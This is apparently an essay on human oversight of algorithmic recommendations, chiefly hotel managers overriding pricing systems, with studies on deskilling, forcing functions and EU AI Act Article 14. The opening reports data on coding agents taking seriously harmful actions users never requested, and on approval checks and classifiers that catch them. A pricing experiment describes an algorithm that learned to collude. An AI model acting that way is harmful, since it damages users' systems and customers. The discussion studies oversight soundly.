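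This is strong evidence that most of the testers weren't checking, but weaker evidence about users in general, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and, like the students in the flight simulator, had little to lose. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session could be due to fatigue, or to testers sensibly learning to expect harmless requests after seeing 50 of them. Either way, a dangerous command late in a session is likely to be approved.

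Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work in terms that the user can judge, and probably appears much less often than a permission request. Frequent requests take a long time to review, since 200 decisions a day at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes. The 39% may include sound plans that users rejected only because they preferred another approach, so it doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

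Some evidence suggests that users' trust is justified. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In a broader sample of agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If most mistakes are easy to undo, a user can reasonably approve many requests without reading them. Both explanations of the 97% could therefore be partly true, and the danger is mainly in approving the few actions that can do lasting damage.

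Data from real sessions suggest that some harmful actions get past manual approval. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% for sessions in *auto mode*, where an automated classifier decides which actions to allow. The same classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

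The comparison of real sessions is less reliable than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The sample included only flagged sessions, so 6.3% is not the rate for all sessions. Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so independent checks of the results are more valuable.

The table shows data that would help to separate the two explanations.

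| Data | If users' trust is justified | If users approve without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to harmful requests in real work | Users reject them much more often than harmless ones, or there are hardly any | Users approve them nearly as often as harmless ones |
| Time spent on each request | Longer when the action could do lasting damage | Short whatever the action |
| Approval rates for a less reliable agent, assigned at random | Lower | Almost the same |
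| What happens after approval | Users seldom have to undo anything | Users often have to repair damage |

Time spent on an approval is the weakest of these tests, because an expert may recognise a safe command in a second. Randomly assigning people to agents of different reliability would be the most informative, since it would show whether trust depends on reliability. Researchers could safely vary how often an agent makes mistakes that are easy to reverse.

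Outside researchers already have some access to the relevant records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes groups that analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, with privacy protections. To test whether users' trust is justified, researchers would also need to know which requests each user approved, how long the user took to decide and whether the action later had to be undone.

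## Measuring overrides and their effect on later data

Suppose the system recommends €120 for a night and predicts that 50 rooms will sell. The manager charges €140 and sells 40. Revenue is €5,600 against a predicted €6,000, so the override seems to have cost the hotel €400. But the €6,000 is the system's own estimate, and the manager may have overridden the price because that estimate looked wrong. Nobody knows how many rooms would have sold at €120. The override raised revenue only if that number was 46 or fewer.

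A forecast only four rooms too high would therefore be enough to reverse the verdict. The forecast may well be too high, because a system that picks the price with the highest predicted revenue from many prices will tend to pick one whose revenue it has overestimated. This makes it unfair to judge managers against the system's predictions.

Comparing overridden nights with accepted ones is also misleading, because managers override on unusual nights. If a manager mostly overrides after a group cancels, the overridden nights might earn €4,000 on average and the others €6,000, even though each override raised revenue by €500. A manager who mostly overrides during festivals will look skilled, even if the system's prices would have earned more.

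### Scoring both forecasts

Forecasts are easier to judge than prices. If the manager changes the forecast, the hotel can keep both versions and see which was closer to the number of rooms sold. Koupriouchina's records from the Dutch hotel allowed this comparison. The method costs little and needs no experiment. It shows which forecast was more accurate on the nights the manager changed, but not whether the change made money.

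The manager's and the system's forecasts have to be made at the same time. Koupriouchina found that accuracy improves considerably as arrival approaches, so comparing a manager's forecast from Thursday with a system forecast from the month before would favour the manager. The hotel should also choose its measure of error before it sees the results. Koupriouchina tried 17 measures, which gave contradictory answers according to Leiden University, so anyone who chooses afterwards can probably find one that favours their side.

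Forecasts are harder to score when they affect the price, which affects how many rooms sell. Suppose the system correctly forecasts that 60 rooms will sell at €120. The manager expects only 40 and lowers the forecast, the system cuts the price to €100, and 70 rooms sell. The system's forecast looks ten rooms too low, although it was right at €120. To avoid this, the hotel has to store the price behind each forecast and recalculate both forecasts at the price it charged. If an 80-room hotel sells out, it also can't tell from its bookings whether a demand forecast of 85 or 110 was better.

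### Estimating b

The same records can be used to estimate b, the fraction of the manager's change that was justified on average. Overriding helps only if b exceeds one half. For forecasts, e is the actual demand minus the system's forecast, and d is the manager's forecast minus the system's. The estimate of b is the sum of e × d divided by the sum of d². The table shows invented data for five nights.

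| System's forecast | Manager's forecast | Rooms demanded | e | d | e × d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 68 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| 50 | 40 | 46 | −4 | −10 | 40 | 100 |
| 70 | 75 | 69 | −1 | 5 | −5 | 25 |
| 40 | 60 | 55 | 15 | 20 | 300 | 400 |
| 65 | 60 | 66 | 1 | −5 | −5 | 25 |

The last two columns add up to 410 and 650, so b is 0.63 and the manager's changes helped, cutting the total squared error from 307 to 137. But without the fourth night, b would be 110/250, or 0.44, and the changes would seem to do harm. An estimate from a few dozen overrides may depend on one or two large ones, so the hotel should leave out each of these in turn and check how much b changes. It should also treat several changes for the same festival as roughly one piece of evidence.

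Prices are harder because nobody ever observes the best price, so e is unknown. Estimating b for prices takes an experiment.

### Randomising overrides

A hotel chain could let managers override the system's prices at a randomly chosen half of its hotels and publish those prices unchanged at the rest, much as the car-parts chain followed its merchants' overrides only in some stores. Comparing the two groups would measure the total effect of letting managers override, including any effect on how closely they watch their bookings, but it wouldn't show which overrides were good.

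It also takes a lot of hotels. Suppose revenue growth varies between similar hotels with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2 points, the chain would need about 390 hotels in each half. Few chains have that many hotels and are willing to take pricing away from half their managers.

The alternative is to let every manager request overrides but carry out only a random share of them, keeping the recommended price on the other nights. The manager wanted a different price on every night in the comparison, so it no longer matters that those nights are unusual. If managers also give a reason for each override, the hotel can compare the results separately for cancellations, festivals and hunches.

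Blocking overrides costs the hotel money because some of them are good. If 1,000 overrides are worth €100 each on average, blocking half of them loses €50,000. Blocking only 100 loses €10,000 but makes the margin of error about two thirds wider. A sensible hotel would also exempt urgent cases, such as a price surge during an attack, so the result would not cover them.

Managers who notice that many of their changes are blocked might also exaggerate later ones or stop making them. Guests can also switch nights. If the hotel blocks an increase for Friday, the cheaper Friday room may attract someone who would otherwise have booked Saturday, which makes Saturday's price look worse than it was. Randomising whole weeks would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent comparisons.

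This experiment makes it possible to estimate b for prices. Let G be the average revenue gained by carrying out an override, and k the revenue lost per unit of squared pricing error. Then G = k(2E[ed] − E[d²]), which rearranges to

b = ½ + G / (2k × E[d²])

Suppose carrying out an override gains €60 on average, k is half a euro and the average squared change is 400. Then b is 0.5 + 60/400, or 0.65. If the demand curve is a straight line and the hotel has rooms to spare, k is the number of bookings lost for each €1 added to the price. To calculate b, the hotel therefore needs to know how guests respond to prices, as well as the result of the experiment.

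All of these estimates depend on records that hotels may not keep. The hotel needs each recommendation as it stood when the manager saw it, the price the hotel published, the times of both, and the bookings that followed at that price. The hotel also needs to know whether the manager opened the recommendation and whether the experiment blocked the change. If the software overwrites yesterday's recommendation with today's, nobody can reconstruct what the manager overrode.

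### When people change during the trial

A manager may treat the hundredth recommendation differently from the first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed this possibility. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects. Their trials randomise whether people see an algorithm's recommendations, not whether they may override them, but a company could vary the right to override in the same way.

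Suppose a chain measures how many prices are close to the best one in the twelfth month of a trial.

| What the managers had seen | Good prices in month 12 |
|---|---|
| No recommendations at any time | 60% |
| Recommendations for the first time in month 12 | 70% |
| Recommendations every month | 66% |
| Recommendations for 11 months, then none | 55% |

The *immediate effect* of the recommendations is 70 − 60, or 10 percentage points. The *habituation effect*, which comes from getting used to them, is 66 − 70, or −4 points. Their sum, 6 points, is the *global effect*, which most trials try to measure. The *skilling effect* is 55 − 60, or −5 points, because managers who lose the recommendations do worse than those who never had them.

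A trial that reported only the 6 points would not show that managers were benefiting less from the system than a newcomer would. They might have started accepting every recommendation or ignoring them all. The four effects can't show which happened, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people as well. The chain could also check whether the managers' extra errors came from accepting wrong recommendations or rejecting right ones.

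Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial to measure all four effects. Some people always see the recommendations, some never do, some start at staggered dates, and some stop at staggered dates. A trial with five periods needs at least ten groups. As the trial goes on, more people have started or stopped, so there are fewer people whose data can be used to estimate the global effect.

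Randomising each decision separately is simpler, but the result can be wrong if habits build up. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and always seeing its recommendations eventually makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, someone who sees only half the recommendations develops half the habit. A long trial of this kind would therefore understate the algorithm's benefit to accuracy by 8 percentage points. The habit is automation bias, but it improves average accuracy here because the algorithm is usually right.

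Carrying out a random share of overrides has a similar weakness, since a manager whose changes take effect half the time has less reason to make them carefully. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, however, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than the simpler trial only with more than about 175 decision-makers when the bias was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Very few companies have thousands of revenue managers, so the simpler trial is probably the better choice for most hotels if they only want the global effect, although it can't separate the other effects without further assumptions.

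### Do people lose the skill to override?

The skilling effect matters because an override requires someone who can still judge a price without help. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI during the three months before and the three months after they began using it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 6% figure mentioned earlier comes from this study, but the fall is 6 percentage points, or about a fifth.

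The study covered several centres, but it was observational and did not randomly assign who used AI or when. Patients examined later may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Comparing these doctors with similar doctors who had never used AI, over the same months, would remove much of this doubt, and random assignment would remove more.

A real drop needn't mean lost skill, either. A doctor who has become used to prompts on the screen may look less carefully for a few weeks after they disappear, and then recover. A double wedge trial could help to distinguish a temporary lapse of attention from lost skill, because people who lose the AI stay without it and researchers can keep measuring their performance. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over years, so a lapse of attention is at least as plausible an explanation. But longer exposure could do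 more damage than a three-month study can detect.

Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on deskilling as nascent, and point out that using an algorithm could instead improve people's skills. A hotel manager who has watched a good system for a year may have learned which events affect demand. To find out, the hotel could occasionally ask managers for a forecast before showing them the system's, and compare their accuracy over time with that of managers who still forecast without a system.

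### When overrides become training data

The double wedge assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. Many hotel systems change during that time because their later forecasts use each night's bookings, including those made at prices the manager changed.

Suppose 120 − p/2 rooms sell at a price of p euros, and the system correctly recommends €120. The manager charges €160 and sells 40 rooms. If the software stores the bookings but treats the recommended €120 as the price charged, it will estimate that demand has fallen by 20 rooms and recommend €100 next time. The manager will see that €100 is too low, override it again and feel vindicated.

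If the software stores the €160, the same override is useful because the system learns how many guests will pay that price. Charging €120 every time could never have provided that information. Managers who believe the system learns from their overrides may therefore be right, even though the system at the nine hotels rarely adopted their prices. It could learn from the resulting bookings without copying the price.

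Learning also affects whether combining the two forecasts is worthwhile. If a system and a manager make independent errors, averaging their forecasts cancels some of the error. Suppose each has an average squared error of 100. Averaging their forecasts lowers it to 50, a gain of 50. If both learn and reduce their squared errors to 40, averaging lowers it to 20, a gain of only 20.

Schwartz, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the accuracy of revenue management system forecasts*, report three hotel studies of how learning affects the benefit of averaging managers' and systems' forecasts. Averaging became less useful with learning when the forecasts were independent. But a manager who overrides a system has already seen its forecast, so the two are related. With related forecasts, learning didn't change the benefit of combining them at 21 days or less before arrival, but increased it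 further ahead. Schwartz and colleagues call the increase surprising. At short range, both forecasts could have improved while the gain from combining them stayed the same, so the result doesn't mean that managers or systems failed to learn.

### Wrong forecasts that confirm themselves

A system's own decisions can also distort its later data without any override. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analyse how wrong assumptions about customers can steadily reduce both sales of expensive tickets and revenue.

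This happens because some customers would pay the high fare but buy the low one if it is available. An airline uses past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for the high fare, a number called the *protection level*. If it reserves too few, these customers buy cheap tickets and high-fare sales fall. The airline interprets this as weak demand for expensive tickets and reserves even fewer seats for the next flight.

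In a 2004 conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello give an example with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who will only pay the low fare arrive first, followed by 50 flexible customers and then 50 who want the high fare. The airline wrongly believes that there are no flexible customers and 75 of each of the other two kinds.

The best protection level is 95 seats, but the airline's model gives 70. Ignoring random variation, reserving 95 seats earns 98.5 and reserving 70 earns 91, so the wrong model costs about 8% of revenue. The loss grows much larger once the airline updates its forecast from actual sales. In ten simulated runs that started with all 100 seats reserved, the protection level fell towards zero, the worst possible value, at which the first 100 customers all pay the low fare and revenue is only 70.

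The sales data make the mistake hard to notice. Once the low fare has sold out, high-fare sales can't exceed the number of seats the airline has reserved, so the records never show how many customers it turned away or how many low-fare buyers would have paid more. Each new forecast fits the latest sales, so the airline could easily conclude that its forecasting was improving.

The same thing could happen at a hotel that sells both discounted and full-price rooms. An experienced manager who remembers when guests paid full price might be right to override the system, but comparing the override with the system's forecast would make it look like a mistake. A manager who reacts to weak full-price sales by releasing more discounted rooms would speed up the spiral. To find out which is happening, the hotel could withhold discounts on a few randomly chosen nights and count how many rooms sell at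 full price.

### Learning about demand from late responses

Hotels can get some of this information without an experiment, because busy managers change prices late. Past prices are usually a poor guide to how guests respond to price, since hotels charge more when demand is high. When Garcia and colleagues left the recommendations out of their 2022 analysis, many estimates implied that higher prices had almost no effect on bookings or even increased them.

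When a manager takes time to accept a recommendation, the price changes later than demand does. Suppose news of a concert raises demand on Monday and the system recommends €140 instead of €120, but the manager is busy and doesn't accept until Thursday. Guests who want to attend the concert see €120 through Wednesday, and similar guests see €140 from Thursday. If the delay had nothing to do with demand, the fall in bookings on Thursday shows how guests respond to the higher price.

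Garcia and colleagues first looked at days when managers accepted a whole week of recommendations for one type of room. They compared bookings just before and after each acceptance with those for similar rooms at other hotels. They estimated that a €1 price increase reduced bookings by about 1.2%, but given the standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. There were 819 such days across the nine hotels, but few of those days had enough bookings before and after the change for a precise estimate.

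They therefore also used all the price changes and controlled for the recommendation, the season and other factors. In this analysis, the median hotel lost 1% of its bookings for every €3 it added to the price. Guests who booked very early were the most sensitive to price, which matters because a system that assumed constant sensitivity would tend to cut prices as the arrival date approached.

Estimates like these can be used to calculate what pricing errors cost. Garcia and colleagues calculate that if each of the roughly 2,000 prices an average hotel has on sale were wrong by €7, the hotel would lose about €40 of profit a day. The figures in their endnote seem to give a loss closer to €10. Either amount is less than an hour of a manager's time costs at €60 an hour, so managers may have been sensible to leave many of those prices alone.

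The same approach could work for other decisions. If a shop manager is slow to follow a recommendation to restock, the sales lost in the meantime show what the extra stock would have been worth. In a simulation, the estimates remained valid even when the recommendations were systematically biased.

The method fails if people depart from recommendations because they have information that the software lacks. Garcia and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who has additional information about a client. If the officer refuses a loan that the software recommended, the client may be a worse risk, so comparing that client with others doesn't isolate the effect of lending. Similarly, if a hotel manager delays a price increase after hearing that the concert may be cancelled, bookings could fall on Thursday because of the cancellation, and the analysis would attribute the drop to the price.

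## Designing the right to override

Managers at the nine hotels could override any price, but they left about 84% of new recommendations unanswered. A right to override is worth little if people have no time to use it, so an organisation has to choose which decisions a person sees, what they can change and how the software presents its recommendation.

### Which decisions reach a person

A hotel can publish most recommended prices automatically and refer to a manager only those outside a set range, such as any price more than 20% above or below last week's. Referring every price to a manager doesn't ensure that anyone will look at it. Publishing them all without review saves the manager's time, but the hotel then publishes every price, including any based on faulty data.

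This works if the range picks out wrong prices reasonably well. In the earlier checking example, 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, each check cost €3, checks caught 60% of the errors, and each error caught saved €200. Checking all 1,000 left the hotel €600 worse off. Now suppose 100 recommendations fall outside the range, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Checking one of these saves an average of 0.12 × 0.60 × €200, or €14.40, so after the €3 cost of each check, the hotel gains €1,140 if the manager checks all 100. The other 900 contain eight wrong prices, so checking one of them saves only about €1.07 on average, which is less than the check costs.

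Referral may also keep the manager alert, because 12% of the prices the manager sees are wrong instead of 2%.

The disadvantage is that nobody sees the eight errors inside the range, and some may be expensive. If the system has no data on a marathon, it recommends an ordinary €120 and nothing triggers a review. The manager therefore needs to be able to change any price, as Zalando's managers can, at least downwards. The hotel could also refer a few randomly chosen prices inside the range for review, to estimate how many are wrong.

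### A price, a fact or a limit

A hotel manager reviewing an algorithm's recommended price can either enter a different final price (an output override) or supply only a fact the algorithm lacks, such as that a festival will add demand for 40 rooms (an input override). An input override keeps the manager's misjudgements about other factors out of the price, but the software must have a place to enter the fact.

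The manager can also set bounds in advance and let the algorithm choose any price within them. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, work out when this improves the result. With a cap, the hotel charges

min(a, h)

where a is the algorithm's price and h is the manager's cap. The cap makes a difference only when a is above h. It helps if, over those cases, the average loss at h is smaller than the average loss at a.

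A cap that is never below the best price can't do harm, because it only lowers prices that are too high. A cap of €1,000 would meet this condition but would rarely take effect. A tighter cap corrects more mistakes but will sometimes hold down a price that ought to be high.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the algorithm is. Suppose the manager's cap is €10 below the best price on one night in five and at or above it on the other four, and the algorithm's prices are normally distributed around the best price. If their standard deviation is €20, the cap reduces the average squared error from 400 to about 263 even on the night when it is too low. If the standard deviation is €4, the cap raises the average squared error on that night from 16 to about 100, an increase of 84. It can lower the error by at most 8 on each of the other four nights, and that total of 32 is too small to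 offset the increase.

Chen and colleagues conclude that human bounds usually add nothing once an algorithm has plenty of data, if its errors keep shrinking as the data grow and the errors in the bounds don't. But they identify three situations in which more data will not correct the algorithm.

Overrides can help when an algorithm doesn't account for competitors' prices. Suppose a 110-room hotel sells 120 − p + 0.4q rooms, where p is its own price and q is a rival hotel's price. In the past, the two prices have always moved together. An algorithm that uses only the hotel's own prices will estimate that a €1 increase loses 0.6 bookings, but it loses one if the rival's price stays the same. The algorithm therefore recommends €100. If the rival charges €80, the hotel earns €5,200 at €100 and €5,760 by matching the rival's price. The best price, €76, would earn only €16 more than matching.

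To apply this rule, a manager charges the lower of the algorithm's price and the rival's, without needing to estimate demand. The rule fails if the rival's price is extremely low. If the rival charges €30, for example, matching it earns €3,060, while staying at €100 earns €3,200.

The algorithm may also assume the wrong shape for the demand curve, such as a straight line when demand is curved. Suppose the hotel has tried €100, €120, €140 and €160 on many similar nights, and €120 earned the most. The manager could require every price for such nights to be between €100 and €140. If the algorithm then recommends €155, the hotel charges €140. This improves profit as long as the best price is in the range and profit falls steadily on either side of it. The manager needs many nights at each price to find the right range, and few hotels have kept prices fixed for long enough.

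The third situation is faulty data. If a booking website reports some reservations twice, the forecast may be ten rooms too high on average, no matter how many years of records the system has. If demand never exceeds 80 rooms, then, ignoring random error, capping the forecast at 70 or more can't make it less accurate. On a night with demand for 80 rooms, the uncapped forecast of 90 and a forecast capped at 70 are both wrong by ten rooms.

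These results are theoretical, and the algorithms in them are simple regressions. A commercial system that tracks competitors and discards duplicate records would leave less for the manager to correct. Still, price bounds suit a busy manager because they take effect every night without anyone opening the pricing screen. But they also go out of date unnoticed. A €180 cap that was sensible last year will lose money every concert night after an arena opens next door.

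### When and how to show the recommendation

To reduce anchoring, software can ask for the manager's own price before it shows the recommendation. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such features with 199 online participants. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's stated confidence when it was unsure. The table shows how well participants chose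 the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that participants who had to reflect did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct compared with 72%, a rough calculation from the averages). The reduction in over-reliance would be more valuable where accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

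The three forcing features did not differ significantly, and adding the AI's stated confidence to the explanation made no significant difference either. Participants rated the systems with these features as more complex. Participants who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong. A hotel that chooses software by asking managers which version they prefer may therefore choose the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

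The AI's mistakes in this experiment were also unusually easy to spot, because it had overlooked a food visible in the picture. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing features failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, particularly those who don't enjoy demanding mental work. More time to think won't help people reject a recommendation if they don't have access to the evidence they need to reject it.

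Forcing people to reflect also takes too long for routine decisions. The median hotel manager would have to update 300 prices, and a 30-second wait for each would take two and a half hours. Forced reflection makes more sense for the few prices that fall outside a set range. Asking for the manager's own price first also shows how far the recommendation changed it, which hotels can't otherwise see.

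Recent tests give little reason to expect explanations to reduce over-reliance, although they seem less troublesome because people can skip them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations led participants without AI experience to switch to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For those with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The experienced group was better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but also rejected nearly half of the good ones. They switched to wrong suggestions more often with bar charts (59.0%) than with text.

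Showing how a system reached its answer can make people less likely to override it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those who also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details accepted right advice more often (74.7%, compared with 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). The separate assessments changed people's decisions mainly when they agreed with each other, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases.

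Across the experiment, participants overrode correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice. Even the group with the most information was right only 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better by accepting all the advice.

Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This is consistent with the good results on law school test questions. For a hotel, a link to the coach company's current booking would probably help more than a paragraph explaining why demand looks strong.

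### Limits, reasons, expiry dates and pay

A hotel can limit how far managers may move a price. In the earlier example of ten overrides, one mistaken increase of €30 left a total squared error of 900. With a €10 limit on changes, the total would have been 100. But during an airline strike, when the recommendation might be €80 too low, the same limit would let the manager correct only €10 of the error.

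Since large changes to company forecasts tended to help more than small ones, a strict limit on the size of overrides may block the most useful ones and allow the least useful. The hotel could instead require a reason or a colleague's approval for large changes and discourage very small ones. On the demand curve used earlier, correcting a €2 error saves €2, which is less than the cost of three minutes of the manager's time.

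A required reason can also show whether the manager knows something new. "Group cancelled this morning" is probably new information, but "We sold out last year" is already in the system's data. The software could list the data it has used beside the reason box, since showing people an algorithm's inputs has helped them avoid counting the same information twice. However, even a short form discourages good overrides along with bad ones, and busy managers may choose the first reason on the list every time.

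Overrides can also outlast the reason for them. If the festival is cancelled and nobody removes the €160 price, the hotel loses €800. The hotel could automatically cancel any override that the manager doesn't confirm after a week. But if the festival is still on and the manager misses the reminder, the price drops back to €120 and the hotel loses €3,200. Automatic expiry is worthwhile here only if more than 80% of unconfirmed overrides are out of date. Wrongly cancelling an override based on a hunch about a quiet Tuesday would cost much less, so the time before an override expires should depend on why the manager made it.

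Pay is harder to get right. Rewarding managers for following recommendations encourages them to accept wrong prices as well as right ones. Rewarding revenue is better, but the Chinese pharmacy managers received a share of revenue and still raised prices too far. Feedback on lost sales might have helped them more than a larger bonus. Owners could also review a season's decisions as a whole, which would give managers less reason to reject good recommendations for fear of blame.

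### Control as a reason to use the algorithm

Restricting overrides too much can lead people to stop using the algorithm. In Dietvorst and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in those experiments changed the forecasts often and made them less accurate.

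Letting people modify the algorithm's forecasts can still improve the average result, because some people who would otherwise rely on their own forecasts will use the algorithm. Suppose the average squared error is 100 for the algorithm and 200 for people working alone. If 53% of people use the algorithm when they can't change its forecasts, the overall average is 147. If 82% use it when they can, the overall average improves as long as their changes don't raise the algorithm's error above about 135. If even a slight right to modify is enough for people to use the algorithm, a tight limit on changes could keep most of these users and prevent most of the added error.

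Those percentages are the average adoption rates that Normann and colleagues found in their pricing experiment. They put 300 participants in charge of simulated firms that competed in pairs. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was no higher than 4. A third of participants set prices themselves. Another third could outsource pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could receive its recommendations and override them. Everyone played five games, each with many rounds.

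The algorithm had learned to collude, meaning it tried to keep prices high instead of competing. It charged 4 as long as the rival did. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4.

| Arrangement | Share using the algorithm | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Does not apply | 2.52 | 3.12 |
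| Outsourcing | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

More people used the algorithm when they could override it, but their firms earned less. Each firm earned 120 a round when both outsourced pricing to the algorithm, but about 69 when both used its recommendations. Participants often undercut a recommended price of 4. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, they charged more in roughly a third or more of cases, which delayed the return to 4. By the last game, firms with access to recommendations charged much less than firms without any algorithm.

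When only one firm outsourced to the algorithm, it earned 57 a round and its rival earned 95, because some rivals repeatedly undercut the algorithm. Those rivals would have earned more by cooperating with it, so Normann and colleagues suggest that they wanted to beat the other player. Participants became less likely to outsource in later games, perhaps because they had seen the algorithm being undercut.

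The overrides in this experiment hurt the firms by breaking up collusion, which was good for their customers, so the results don't show that overriding makes prices less accurate. A mistaken override also did unusual damage because the algorithm's response could keep prices low for several rounds, while a wrong forecast doesn't affect anyone's strategy. The experiment still shows that a high adoption rate is a poor measure of success, because people can adopt an algorithm and then override the recommendations that would have made it useful to them.

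### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and requires a design that enables overseers to stay aware of it.

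These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not hotel pricing. Article 14 would therefore normally apply to software a hotel used to rank job applicants, but not to its pricing system.

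Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objected in 2022 that people often can't do the oversight that such rules assume. A rule may then make a faulty algorithm look safe and leave the overseer to take the blame for its mistakes. Bainbridge made a similar complaint about the operator's impossible task. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that debates about oversight usually focus on the person operating the system, although the person affected also needs a way to question the decision. A job applicant may know that the software misread their employment history even if the recruiter has no reason to suspect it.

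One reply is that Article 14 requires companies to design for effective oversight instead of just telling somebody to supervise. People can also oversee systems usefully in some conditions, as the child-protection workers did when they resisted wrong risk scores. And stopping an obviously malfunctioning system is much easier than judging whether each recommendation is slightly wrong.

This answers only part of Green's objection. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has an override button, but not that people will press it at the right times. Making overseers aware of automation bias isn't enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice they received contained errors. Green proposed requiring government agencies to show evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that people can carry out the planned oversight. For a hiring system, this could mean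 planting errors in the recommendations for a realistic set of applications, then counting how many errors recruiters catch and how many sound recommendations they reject.
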